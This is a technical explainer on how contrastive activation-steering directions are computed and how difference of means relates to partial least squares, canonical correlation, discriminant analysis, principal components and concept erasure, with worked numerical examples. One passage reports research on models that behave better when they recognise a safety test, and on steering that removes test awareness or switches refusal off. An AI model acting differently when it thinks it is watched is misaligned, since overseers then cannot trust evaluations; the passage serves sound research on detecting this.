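# What Contrastive Steering Directions Capture: An Analysis with Partial Least Squares and Canonical Correlation

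## How steering directions are computed from pairs of examples

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its stored weights. The alteration follows a direction, which researchers usually compute from contrasting examples, such as truthful and untruthful answers or fair and prejudiced ones. The sets of examples are often small. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put the usual size at 5 to 128 examples in *Representation Engineering*, while the models hold thousands of numbers for every word they process. With so many numbers and so few examples, some direction will nearly always separate the two sides. That direction may reflect truthfulness or bias, or it may reflect an accident of the examples, such as longer answers on one side. Statisticians have long used partial least squares and canonical correlation analysis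 on data with many variables and few examples, and their findings are relevant to how much researchers should trust a steering direction.

### Activations and two ways to change them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used for some of the experiments in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current vector. The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer for one token is an *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary,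 picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

The model's last step, which converts the final activation *h* into token scores, shows why adding a vector changes the output. The model stores an output vector *u* for each vocabulary token, and the token's score is the dot product *u · h*, found by multiplying matching entries of *u* and *h* and summing the results. Adding *v* to *h* changes the score by *u · v*, so tokens whose output vectors point along *v* become more likely. This calculation leaves out a rescaling step just before the conversion. Turner and colleagues found that intervening in the middle layers was most effective. The effect on the scores is harder to trace there because every later layer works from the shifted activation.

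Most methods use one of two operations:

- Addition: *h′ = h + αv*, where the number *α* sets the strength.
- Projection: *h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v*, which removes the part of *h* that lies along *v*.

If *h* = (3, 1) and *v* = (1, 1), adding *v* with *α* = 1 gives (4, 2), and projecting out *v* gives (1, −1), which has no component along *v*. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whereas projection removes however much of *v* each activation already contained.

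### One pair for truthfulness, one for bias

A *demonstration pair* is one prompt with two completions, a positive one that shows the target property and a negative one that shows its opposite. For truthfulness, many researchers start from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions written around common misconceptions. For a question about what medieval scholars believed about the shape of the Earth, the positive completion could be "Scholars thought the Earth was round" and the negative one could be "Scholars thought the Earth was flat".

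For bias, a common source of pairs is *BBQ* (Parrish et al., 2021), a question set built from attested stereotypes. In one item, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, a 72-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while the grandson asks for one at the front, and the question is "Who was hearing impaired?" The text doesn't contain the answer, so the positive completion is "Not enough information". The negative completion is the stereotyped answer, "The 72 year old".

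From here the procedure is the same for both. Run the model on the prompt with the positive completion and record the activation at the last token, at one chosen layer. The last token is the usual choice because, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, attention (the mechanism by which a layer draws on earlier tokens) lets that position collect information from all the preceding text. Do the same with the negative completion, and subtract. Then repeat for all *n* pairs and average:

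*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻*)

Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one, which is why the method is called *difference of means*. Steering adds *αv* to the activation at the same layer for each token the model generates. A negative *α* steers in the opposite direction.

### Where the method came from and what people use it for

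Before 2023, researchers had steered language models by adding vectors, but they found those vectors by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections. Subtracting the activations of contrasting examples made this search unnecessary. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (June 2023), Li, Patel and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, which are sub-units of a layer, from the average for false answers towards the average for true ones. On LLaMA-7B, this shift brought a combined score for truthful and informative answers to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for a trained classifier's direction and 31.2% for a random direction. Two months later, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which computes a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's. With a vector for weddings, over 90% of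 GPT-2-XL's completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

In October, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which used the first principal component of the paired differences, the direction along which they vary most. In December, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) returned to the plain average, taken over hundreds of multiple-choice questions that ended in the letter A or B. Results varied considerably by behaviour. For corrigibility, here a model's consent to being changed by its developers, adding the vector raised the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, the probability started at 0.63 and fell slightly whether the vector was added or subtracted. Larger multiples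 of the vectors degraded the text.

By 2024 researchers were using differences of means to switch refusal of harmful requests on and off, and the method has continued to perform well. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared steering methods at the same layer of a Llama chat model. On refusal questions the difference of means reached 90% accuracy and the principal component 64%. Part of that gap may come from the setup. Principal component analysis subtracts the average difference before finding the direction of greatest variation, so it can remove the shift that the difference of means captures. Zou and colleagues alternate the sign of the differences for properties such as honesty, which turns the shift into variation, but Im and Li's formula doesn't include this step.

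One prominent use of steering vectors in 2026 is in safety testing, where a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a certain kind of code annotation mainly during evaluations, then suppressed the habit with a vector taken from the model before this training. Developers also use steering in their own products. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic listed steering vectors among the hidden safeguards meant to limit Claude Fable 5's help with building frontier models. Anthropic withdrew the hidden measures within 48 hours, after protests.

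Anthropic also suppressed contrastive directions for test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, the model then cooperated more with human misuse. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test, or the directions may also have contained something else, such as general caution, which the intervention removed.

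### Sampling error and systematic error

The difficulty is that subtraction has no access to the experimenter's intentions. The average difference between the two sides contains the target property and everything else that differs systematically between them. Write the difference for pair *i* as

*dᵢ = t + b + eᵢ*

where *t* is the average shift due to the target property, *b* is the average shift due to every other systematic difference (the *dataset artefacts*), and *eᵢ* is whatever is peculiar to that pair, with an average of zero over all the pairs one might have drawn. The steering direction is then *t + b* plus the average of the *eᵢ*.

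*Sampling error* is that last average, and it shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Suppose *eᵢ* has 1,600 entries that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The error then has a typical length of 40 with one pair, 4 with a hundred and 0.4 with ten thousand. *Systematic error* is *b*, which does not depend on *n*.

The answer letters in Panickssery and colleagues' format can cause either error. They report that activations separate by letter whatever the behaviour. Let *δ* be the difference between an activation read at "A" and one read at "B". If the positive answer carries the letter A in 80% of pairs, the average contains 0.8*δ* − 0.2*δ* = 0.6*δ*, and adding more pairs with the same imbalance does not change this. If the letters are assigned at random, only chance imbalance remains, roughly 0.1*δ* with a hundred pairs.

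Panickssery and colleagues argue that pairing cancels confounding variables and that hundreds of pairs reduce noise. Pairing cancels whatever the prompt contributes equally to both sides, but it cannot cancel a difference between the completions themselves. In the concert-hall pair, for example, only the positive completion declines to name anybody. If every pair in the set has this form, a direction for "unbiased" is also a direction for "declines to answer".

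Im and Li prove that the difference of means is the constant shift that minimises the average squared distance between the shifted negative activations and their positive partners. The theorem holds for any set of pairs, so if the pairs are full of artefacts, the shift reproduces those too. They note that the quality of the data limits the result.

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, derive the systematic part of the error for a simple case. Suppose a fraction *π* of the examples comes from the right distribution and the rest has an average displacement *μ*. The expected error in the class average is then (1 − *π*)*μ*, which does not depend on the sample size. Better selection reduces this error. If half the examples are right, and a filter keeps 80% of the right ones and 10% of the others, the error falls to about 22% of its former size. They also computed refusal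 directions from seven datasets, each with 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers. On the model Tülu-3-8B, a score for how often a direction could flip the model's response ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 depending on the dataset. Each direction came from one random draw, so chance may account for some of the spread.

The direction also depends on how the prompts are worded. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. These directions differed but steered about equally well, so steering well is weak evidence that a direction is the only one for a property.

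A direction can stabilize after a few examples and still be wrong. Li and colleagues compared the direction from part of their questions with the direction from all of them, and found that the similarity rose quickly with few examples. This is evidence that sampling error is small, although the overlap between the part and the whole inflates the similarity somewhat. An artefact that runs through all the questions would also raise the similarity, because it would appear in both directions.

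### Covariance, partial least squares and canonical correlation

Separating *t* from *b* requires describing how activations vary together with several properties at once. *Covariance* describes how two variables vary together. It is the average, over the samples, of the product of the two variables' deviations from their own averages. It is positive if the variables tend to rise together and zero if they have no linear relationship. For two sets of variables, the *cross-covariance matrix* contains the covariance between each member of one set and each member of the other.

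This invented example has four completions. Each is labeled by whether it is true and whether it is long, and its activation has only two entries, *x₁* and *x₂*.

| Completion | Truth | Length | *x₁* | *x₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, long | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| true, short | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| untrue, long | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| untrue, short | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

All the columns average zero, so each covariance is an average of products. The covariance of *x₁* with truth is (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2, and with length it is 1. For *x₂*, the covariance is 1 with truth and 2 with length. The difference of means between true and untrue completions is (4, 2). If the dataset had contained only long true completions and short untrue ones, the difference would be (6, 6), which is the truth shift (4, 2) plus the length shift (2, 4), or *t + b* in the notation above.

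*Singular value decomposition* breaks a matrix into pairs of directions called singular vectors, one for its rows and one for its columns, and gives each pair a strength called a singular value. The matrix is the sum of the pairs' outer products, each multiplied by its singular value. In the example, the strongest pair has singular value 3 and weights *x₁* and *x₂* equally on one side and truth and length equally on the other. The weaker pair has singular value 1 and contrasts *x₁* with *x₂*, and truth with length. So the leading direction blends truth and length equally, even though the two labels are uncorrelated across the four rows. Spectral editing of activations, a steering method from 2024, projects activations using singular vectors of this kind.

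*Partial least squares* (PLS) is a family of methods built on this decomposition. It finds a direction in each set of variables so that the weighted sums along those directions, called scores, have the largest possible covariance. Herman Wold developed it for economics and the social sciences in the 1960s and 1970s. Chemists then adopted it to predict a sample's composition from its light spectrum, where there may be a few dozen samples, each measured at hundreds of wavelengths. It is now common in brain imaging and genomics. If truth is the only label in the example, PLS returns the direction (2, 1), which is proportional to the difference of means.

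*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, maximises correlation instead of covariance. In effect, it rescales each set of variables by its own covariance before the decomposition, so large values give a direction no advantage. The two components in the example have covariances of 3 and 1, but both have a correlation of exactly 1, so CCA ranks them equally. Psychologists, ecologists and neuroscientists use CCA to relate two sets of measurements, and machine-learning researchers use it to compare the layers of neural networks. The rescaling makes the results unreliable when there are few samples. With 100 completions and 1,600 activation entries, CCA can almost always find a direction whose scores correlate perfectly with the labels, even if the labels are random.

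## The difference of means as a partial least squares direction

In the example with four completions, partial least squares (PLS) with truth as the only label returned the direction of the difference of means, as it does for every dataset. Subtracting one average activation from the other therefore gives the direction of the first PLS weight vector, so what statisticians know about that vector with few samples also applies to steering directions. Other common methods differ mainly in how they treat the spread of the activations around their averages. The choice of method can matter a great deal. On one invented dataset below, three standard methods return directions 2, 27 and 86 degrees away from the axis that carries the target property.

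### The covariance between activations and labels

Take *n* positive and *n* negative activations. Label each positive one *y* = +1 and each negative one *y* = −1, and shift all the activations so that their overall average is zero. The labels already average zero, because the two sides are the same size. The covariance between the activations and the label is then the average of their products:

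(1/2*n*) Σ *yᵢhᵢ* = (1/2*n*)(Σ *hᵢ⁺* − Σ *hᵢ⁻*) = ½(*μ⁺* − *μ⁻*) = ½*v*

Here *μ⁺* and *μ⁻* are the average positive and negative activations, and *v* is the difference of means. The labels only put a plus sign before one group and a minus sign before the other. If a fraction *p* of the activations is in the positive group, the covariance is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*v*, so unequal group sizes change its length but not its direction.

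PLS finds the unit vector *w* whose scores, *w · h*, have the largest covariance with the label. That covariance is ½(*w · v*), which is largest when *w* points in the same direction as *v*, so *w* is *v* divided by its length. Rosipal and Krämer (2006), in *Overview and Recent Advances in Partial Least Squares*, give the general rule, in which *w* is the leading eigenvector of *XᵀYYᵀX*, with the activations as the rows of *X* and the labels in *Y*. (The leading eigenvector is the one that the matrix stretches most without turning.) The usual PLS algorithm finds *w* iteratively, but with a single label it needs only one iteration. The algorithm in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis* (2018) computes the weights directly as *XᵀY*.

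A single label also means that the cross-covariance matrix has only one column, so its singular value decomposition gives only one pair of directions. The earlier example had two labels, truth and length, and therefore two components. When the only label is "truthful or not", any shift due to length is included in *v* and cannot appear as a separate component.

Chemists sorted samples into classes with PLS for years without a formal account of why it worked, since the method was meant for regression. Barker and Rayens (2003), in *Partial least squares for discrimination*, supplied one. For several classes, *Y* has a column of zeros and ones for each class but the last. PLS then maximises a product of three quantities: the variance of the activation scores, the squared correlation between the two sets of scores, and the variance of the label scores. Rosipal and Krämer recount that Barker and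 Rayens considered the last of these meaningless for class labels and proposed dropping it. The weight vectors are then the eigenvectors of

*H* = Σ *n_g* (*μ_g* − *μ*)(*μ_g* − *μ*)*ᵀ*

where *n_g* and *μ_g* are the size and average of class *g*, and *μ* is the overall average. This between-class matrix records how far the class averages lie from one another. It contains nothing about the spread within a class. With two equal classes it reduces to (*n*/2)*vvᵀ*, and its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is *v*. Dropping the label variance makes no difference in this case, because a single column of labels has a fixed variance.

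Barker and Rayens concluded that PLS is preferable to principal component analysis for reducing the number of variables when separating classes. According to *Partial least squares discrimination with heterogeneous covariance structures*, Liu and Rayens later proved this for two groups, using the probability of misclassification as the measure. Both results concern the classes as labelled, so a method that separates them better may be relying partly on an artefact.

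### Canonical correlation gives linear discriminant analysis

CCA maximises correlation, so it divides the covariance by the standard deviation of the scores. Let *C* be the covariance matrix of all the activations, so that the scores along *w* have variance *wᵀCw*. The squared correlation with the label is then proportional to

(*w · v*)² / (*wᵀCw*)

Substituting *u* = *C*^½*w* turns this into (*u · C*^−½*v*)² / ‖*u*‖², which is largest when *u* points along *C*^−½*v*. Converting back gives *w* = *C*⁻¹*v*. The CCA direction is therefore the same difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance. If the entries are uncorrelated, this divides each entry of *v* by its variance.

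*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which Ronald Fisher developed for classifying samples, uses *S*⁻¹*v*, where *S* is the covariance within the classes, averaged over the two. The class averages lie half of *v* on either side of the overall average, so *C* = *S* + ¼*vvᵀ*. A standard identity for the inverse of such a sum gives

*C*⁻¹*v* = *S*⁻¹*v* / (1 + ¼*vᵀS*⁻¹*v*)

The denominator is a number, so the two vectors have the same direction. Rosipal and Krämer credit this equivalence to M. S. Bartlett, who published it in 1938. Rosipal notes in *Kernel Partial Least Squares for Nonlinear Regression and Discrimination* that an ordinary least squares regression that predicts labels of +1 and −1 also has coefficients proportional to the LDA direction.

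The difference of means and LDA agree when *S* is spherical, meaning that the activations spread equally in all directions. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, add that the two are strongly aligned whenever *S*, with a constant added to its diagonal, has a bounded condition number. The condition number *κ* is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. The guarantee weakens as *κ* grows. In the worst case, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 2√*κ*/(*κ* + 1), so the angle can reach 19 degrees for *κ* = 2, 62 degrees for *κ* = 16 and 79 degrees for *κ* = 100.

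Papers on steering sometimes overlook this condition. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes the difference of means as the direction that "maximally separates" the two classes. This is correct if separation is measured by the distance between the class means. It holds only in special cases, such as a spherical *S*, if separation is measured by that distance relative to the spread, which determines how much the classes overlap.

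### Principal components of the pair differences

Representation engineering works from the paired differences, *dᵢ* = *hᵢ⁺* − *hᵢ⁻*. In its uncentred form, it looks for the vector *w* of length 1 that makes the average of (*w · dᵢ*)² as large as possible. The solution is the leading eigenvector of

*M* = *D* + *vvᵀ*

where *D* is the covariance matrix of the differences. The term *vvᵀ* comes from the average shift and *D* comes from the variation of individual pairs around it. The principal component lies near *v* only if the average shift is large compared with that variation.

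One advantage of the method is that a researcher doesn't need to know which member of each pair is the positive one, because reversing the sign of any *dᵢ* leaves (*w · dᵢ*)² unchanged. The difference of means can't be computed without labels. Zou and colleagues used no labels unless they said otherwise, and pointed out that unlabelled examples are free of annotation bias. The drawback is that the component's sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to work out afterwards which end is positive.

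Centring the differences first removes *vvᵀ* and leaves only *D*. *Dialz*, a software toolkit for steering (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), uses the uncentred formula by default. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses 4,000 pairs of slow and fast reasoning and reverses half of the differences, much as Zou and colleagues do for honesty, so the result is close to the uncentred component. It then fixes the sign and checks the direction on 2,000 other pairs.

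*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a centred variant that combines the leading components of the centred differences and rescales the result to the length of the difference of means. Because the differences are centred, these components describe variation around the average shift rather than the shift itself.

Centring also matters when every pair differs by exactly the same vector *v*, a case that Im and Li use against the method. After centring, the differences have no variance, so the first principal component is undefined, as they observe. Without centring, *M* equals *vvᵀ* and the first component recovers *v* up to sign and length.

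### Several directions from one dataset

Suppose activations have two entries, and the positive and negative averages differ by (1, 0.5). The target property causes the difference in the first entry, and an artefact causes the difference in the second. The angle between a direction and the first axis measures how much of the artefact the direction contains. Within each class, the entries are uncorrelated, with variance 0.25 in the first and 4 in the second. The noise is independent between the two members of a pair.

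The difference of means is (1, 0.5), which lies 27 degrees from the first axis. LDA divides each entry by its variance and gives (1/0.25, 0.5/4) = (4, 0.125), at 2 degrees. Subtracting two independent activations doubles the variances to 0.5 and 8, so *M* has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 8.25). The principal component is the leading eigenvector of *M*. It lies at 86 degrees, almost along the artefact's axis, because the noise has more variance along that axis.

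LDA looks like the obvious choice on this dataset, but its direction depends on the variance of each entry. If the variance of the second entry falls from 4 to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the LDA direction becomes (1/0.25, 0.5/0.01) = (4, 50), at 85 degrees. The uncentred principal component moves to 20 degrees, and the difference of means stays at 27 degrees.

| Direction | Angle, noisy artefact | Correctly classified | Angle, quiet artefact | Correctly classified |
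|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (PLS) | 27° | 71% | 27° | 89% |
| Discriminant analysis (CCA) | 2° | 84% | 85° | 99.6% |
| Principal component, uncentred | 86° | 56% | 20° | 88% |
| Principal component, centred | 90° | 55% | 0° | 84% |

The percentages assume normally distributed activations and a cut-off halfway between the class averages. They contain no sampling error, so more data would not change them. In the quiet case, the centred component lies exactly along the target's axis only because that axis is now the noisier one.

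The quiet case is realistic because many artefacts hardly vary within a class. If every positive completion ends in the same phrase and no negative one does, the activations may contain a direction along which each class is nearly constant. Truthfulness, however, appears in answers about history, medicine and law, and its effect on the activations probably varies with the topic. LDA gives large weights to features that vary little within a class, so it gives the artefact a large weight. In the example, the direction that classifies 99.6% of the activations correctly is almost entirely artefact, so high accuracy on data with the same flaw is not evidence that a direction captures the intended concept.

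Assuming independent noise makes the principal component look worse than it would if the noise were correlated within pairs. Two completions of one prompt share much of their noise, and subtraction cancels the shared part. If the noise in the two members of a pair has correlation *r*, then *D* = 2(1 − *r*)*S*. In the noisy dataset, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the principal component's angle from 86 degrees to 45, and a correlation of 0.99 reduces it to 28, close to that of the difference of means. The difference of means and LDA don't change with *r*, because both use only the averages and the spread within each class. Representation engineering therefore works better when the two completions match more closely in everything except the target property.

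Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested a version that needs no matched partners. It subtracts the average negative activation from each positive one and takes the leading singular vector without further centring. This halves the noise compared with independent pairs, and in the noisy example the direction would lie at 81 degrees. On real models it did slightly worse than the difference of means. In steering towards personality traits, scored from 0 to 100, it reached 71.8 on Qwen3-8B and 75.8 on Gemma-2-9B, while the difference of means reached 77.2 on both. For emotions, the gaps ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 points across the three models tested. These gaps are much smaller than those Im and Li found between the difference of means and the principal component, which were as large as 48 percentage points in accuracy. Centring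 may account for part of the discrepancy, though the models, behaviours and scoring also differ.

### Three routes between the difference of means and discriminant analysis

The difference of means ignores the covariance within classes, and LDA corrects for it fully. *Ridge regularisation* covers the ground between them. Rosipal and Krämer describe a scheme called canonical ridge analysis, which for a single label gives

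*w*(*γ*) ∝ ((1 − *γ*)*C* + *γI*)⁻¹*v*

where *I* is the identity matrix and *γ* runs from 0 to 1. At *γ* = 0 this is CCA, and therefore LDA. At *γ* = 1 the covariance drops out and only *v* remains. In between, the added constant limits how much weight a direction can gain from having a small variance. It also makes the inverse exist when there are fewer activations than entries, as there usually are in steering. At *γ* = 1 there is nothing to invert, which is one reason the difference of means works at all with a few dozen pairs.

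| *γ* | Angle, noisy artefact | Angle, quiet artefact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant analysis) | 2° | 85° |
| 0.1 | 3° | 56° |
| 0.5 | 7° | 32° |
| 0.9 | 20° | 27° |
| 1 (difference of means) | 27° | 27° |

Less regularisation is better when the artefact is noisy, and more is better when it is quiet. We can't tell from the labels which case applies, because the artefact and the target property have identical labels. Ridge regularisation also can't reduce the angle below 27 degrees in the quiet case, because *v*, the direction at the strongest regularisation, still contains the artefact's shift. Choosing the regularisation strength by how well *w* classifies held-out pairs from the same source would favour *γ* = 0 in both columns.

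Another option is to add PLS components. After the first component, the algorithm subtracts what the first set of scores explains from the activations and repeats the covariance calculation on the remainder. Rosipal and Krämer show that regression on the first *p* components is the least-squares fit with its coefficients restricted to linear combinations of *v*, *Cv*, *C*²*v*, and so on up to *C*^(*p*−1)*v*. With one component, the coefficients must be proportional to *v*. In the noisy example, *Cv* is about (0.56, 2.16), which lies mostly along the second axis, and the two-component solution is proportional to 1.14*v* − 0.25*Cv* = (1, 0.03), which is again the LDA direction. Adding the second component removes the part of *v* that lay along the noise.

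Brereton and Lloyd (2014), in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis*, proved that when classes are of equal size, PLS with one component assigns each sample to the class with the nearer average, and PLS with all the components classifies exactly as LDA does. The number of components thus has much the same role as *γ*, but it can only take whole-number values.

The last of the three is to train a logistic probe, a classifier that converts *w · h* into a probability. Gradient descent adjusts *w* until the probabilities fit the labels. If training starts at *w* = 0, the probe initially assigns every activation a probability of one half, so every example has the same influence on the first step. Im and Li calculate that step as (*η*/4)*v*, where *η* is the step size, so it points exactly along the difference of means. Later steps give more influence to the examples that the probe still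 gets wrong. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there is plenty of data, the probe eventually reaches the LDA direction.

Training usually doesn't converge when there are fewer examples than entries in *w*. Some direction then separates the training examples perfectly, and the loss can always fall further if *w* grows longer, so the result depends on when training stops and on any penalty for length. A "probe direction" in a paper may therefore lie close to the difference of means or far from it, depending on settings that readers seldom examine.

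### What Im and Li prove about the difference of means

The theorem of Im and Li, that the difference of means is the best constant shift from negative activations to their positive partners, follows from one identity. For any candidate shift *c*, the expected squared distance that remains is

*E*‖*d* − *c*‖² = *E*‖*d* − *v*‖² + ‖*v* − *c*‖²

The first term on the right doesn't involve *c*, and the second is zero only when *c* = *v*. Im and Li reach the same conclusion by setting the derivative to zero. They assume only that the distribution of pairs has finite averages. The classes don't need to be normal, equally spread or linearly separable. Strictly, the differences also need a finite variance, because otherwise the expected squared distance is infinite for every shift.

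Even the best constant shift can leave most of the distance between partners. In the noisy example, it lowers the average squared distance from 9.75 to 8.5, a 13% reduction. The remainder is variation that no constant vector can remove.

The difference of means and LDA solve different problems, so the theorem doesn't show that the difference of means is better in general. The difference of means, *v*, is the vector to add when moving one cloud of points onto another, even if the axes are rescaled before measuring the distance, while LDA's *S*⁻¹*v* is the direction to use when deciding which cloud a point came from. Steering by adding a vector is a problem of moving points, which is a reason to expect the difference of means to steer well even where a probe classifies better. But the proof covers only positions at one layer, not the later layers that turn the shifted activation into text.

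Im and Li's experiments mostly agree with this expectation. They chose each method's strength on separate validation questions, and the difference of means then had the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours they tested with multiple-choice questions. It reached 80% on questions about self-awareness, against 36% for the logistic probe, and 90% on corrigibility, against 82%. A plot of the corrigibility activations showed that the probe's vector had a similar direction to the difference of means but was much shorter, so length may explain part of its lower score. Im and Li tried multipliers up to 3, which would only partly make up for the difference in length.

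The results were less clear on open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated how far the answers changed between positive and negative steering. The difference of means had the largest effect for four behaviours and the probe for three. On corrigibility, the probe's effect was 7.58 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.28 for the difference of means.

On questions that the model already answered in the desired way, adding the difference of means lowered the probability of the desired answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while adding the probe's vector raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. The theorem allows for the drop, since its objective measures only the effect on negative activations. The same shift moves a positive activation past the region where positive activations normally lie. Im and Li conclude that a direction is tied to the distribution of data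 it came from, and they didn't test how steering transfers to new kinds of input.

### Erasing a concept with the same covariance

*Concept erasure* removes a property from activations so that no linear classifier can recover it. Zou and colleagues list several methods from 2023, two of which use the cross-covariance between activations and labels. Shao and colleagues project out the leading singular vectors of this cross-covariance. For a single label, the only such vector is *v*, so their method is the projection described earlier, applied to the difference of means. Removing the component along *v* makes the two class means equal, so the activations have zero covariance with the label and a linear classifier cannot recover it.

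The other method is LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, by Belrose and colleagues. It reaches zero covariance with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. With one label its formula reduces to

*h′* = *h* − *v* · (*w · (h − μ)*) / (*w · v*), where *w* = *C*⁻¹*v*

LEACE uses the LDA direction to measure how much of the property an activation contains, then changes the activation along the difference of means. Suppose an activation in the noisy dataset lies at (0, 2) relative to the overall average. Plain projection subtracts (0.8, 0.4) from it, because the point has a sizeable component along *v*. LEACE subtracts only (0.06, 0.03), because a value of 2 on the second axis is ordinary noise in this dataset and is weak evidence of the class. The mean squared change over the whole dataset is 0.62 for LEACE and 1.31 for plain projection.

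When the artefact varies little within each class, the LDA direction in the formula lies almost entirely along the artefact's axis. The amount LEACE removes from each activation then depends mainly on how strongly the artefact is present, although the change is still made along (1, 0.5). After either method, a linear classifier cannot recover the labels. A probe's failure after erasure therefore confirms that the labelled difference is gone, but does not show whether that difference was truthfulness, answer length or both.

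## Decomposing the covariance between paired activations

The covariance between activations and a single label gives only one direction. Spectral editing of activations (SEA) replaces the label with a second set of activations and uses the cross-covariance matrix of the two sets. That matrix has thousands of columns, so it can give as many directions as there are demonstration pairs. SEA uses how the two sets vary from one question to the next, but its calculation removes the average difference between truthful and untruthful completions, which is all that the difference of means uses.

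### From three activations to two projections

*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses three activations from each demonstration pair: the usual *h⁺* and *h⁻* from the ends of the two completions, and a neutral activation *h* from the last token of the prompt alone. (An earlier definition in the paper adds the model's own completion to the prompt, but the description of the procedure doesn't.) All three are outputs of the multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, recorded before the model adds them to the residual stream.

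The procedure for one layer has six steps:

1. Compute two matrices, Ω⁺ = (1/*n*) Σ *hᵢ*(*hᵢ⁺*)*ᵀ* and Ω⁻ = (1/*n*) Σ *hᵢ*(*hᵢ⁻*)*ᵀ*. Each holds the average product of every neutral entry with every entry of a completion's activation.
2. Decompose each matrix into singular vectors. The left vectors are directions for the neutral activations, and the right vectors are directions for the completions.
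3. For each matrix, find the smallest *k* for which the first *k* squared singular values make up at least a share *K* of the total.
4. Let *A* be the projection onto the first *k⁺* left vectors of Ω⁺, and *B* the projection onto the first *k⁻* left vectors of Ω⁻. The positive projection is *A*, which keeps what the neutral activations share most with the truthful completions. The negative projection is *I* − *B*, which removes what they share most with the untruthful ones.
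5. While the model runs, apply both projections to the activation *z* of every token and add the results.
6. Rescale each entry so that its sum of squares over all the tokens is the same as before the edit.

Qiu and colleagues repeat this for the last *L* layers. Their best setting for truthfulness in a 32-layer model was *K* = 99.8% and *L* = 21. Their index range for the negative side also keeps the *k⁻*-th vector. The calculations below drop it because the stated aim is to remove the directions of greatest covariance.

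Squaring the singular values gives the largest ones most of the weight, so a few directions can be enough to reach the 99.8% threshold. Qiu and colleagues observed that the values fall roughly exponentially. If each were 10% smaller than the one before, the first 30 of the 4,096 directions in Llama 2 7B's activation space would reach the threshold. The positive projection would then discard 4,066 dimensions, and the negative projection would discard 30.

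SEA's rescaling holds an entry's overall size fixed, so the edit can only redistribute that size among the tokens or change signs. Adding a steering vector, by contrast, can make an entry larger throughout a text. If the formula were applied to one token at a time, it could change only the signs. The published sum covers the prompt and the completion together, so when the model scores a candidate answer, later tokens also affect the rescaling of earlier ones.

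A non-linear version passes each entry through a function, edits the result and then applies an approximate inverse. It did much better than the linear version on the BBQ bias questions. The highest-scoring of its three functions there was exp(−*z*²/2*α*²), but the published inverse for it returns *z*² instead of *z*, so an entry of −0.5 becomes 0.25 even if the projections change nothing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse loses information and attribute the non-linear version's lower scores on unrelated tasks to this loss.

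*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) later applied the construction to attention keys, the vectors that determine how much the model draws on each token. It uses neutral, positive and negative versions of the keys to make a model attend to a marked part of its prompt.

### Partial least squares without a label

If the activations have zero mean, Ω⁺ is the cross-covariance matrix of *h* and *h⁺*, so decomposing it is PLS with activations as both sets of variables. The labels determine which completions go into which matrix, but are not variables in either. Every *h⁺* comes from a truthful completion, so its label is always +1, and a constant has zero covariance with any variable.

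Subtracting the two covariance matrices shows what distinguishes them. Covariance is linear, so

Cov(*h*, *h⁺*) − Cov(*h*, *h⁻*) = Cov(*h*, *h⁺* − *h⁻*) = Cov(*h*, *d*)

where *d* = *t* + *b* + *e* is the difference within a pair, as before. The average shifts *t* and *b* are constants, so they drop out and leave Cov(*h*, *e*). SEA therefore depends on the part of the difference that the difference of means treats as noise, and only to the extent that this part varies with the prompt.

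Mean-centering the activations removes the average effect of truthfulness and any artefact of the same size in every pair, such as a fixed closing phrase, but not artefacts that vary with the question. For instance, if truthful answers are longer only when the question is complicated, the length difference covaries with whatever the neutral activation encodes about complexity.

Before the rescaling, the edited activation is

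*Az* + (*I* − *B*)*z* = *z* + (*A* − *B*)*z*

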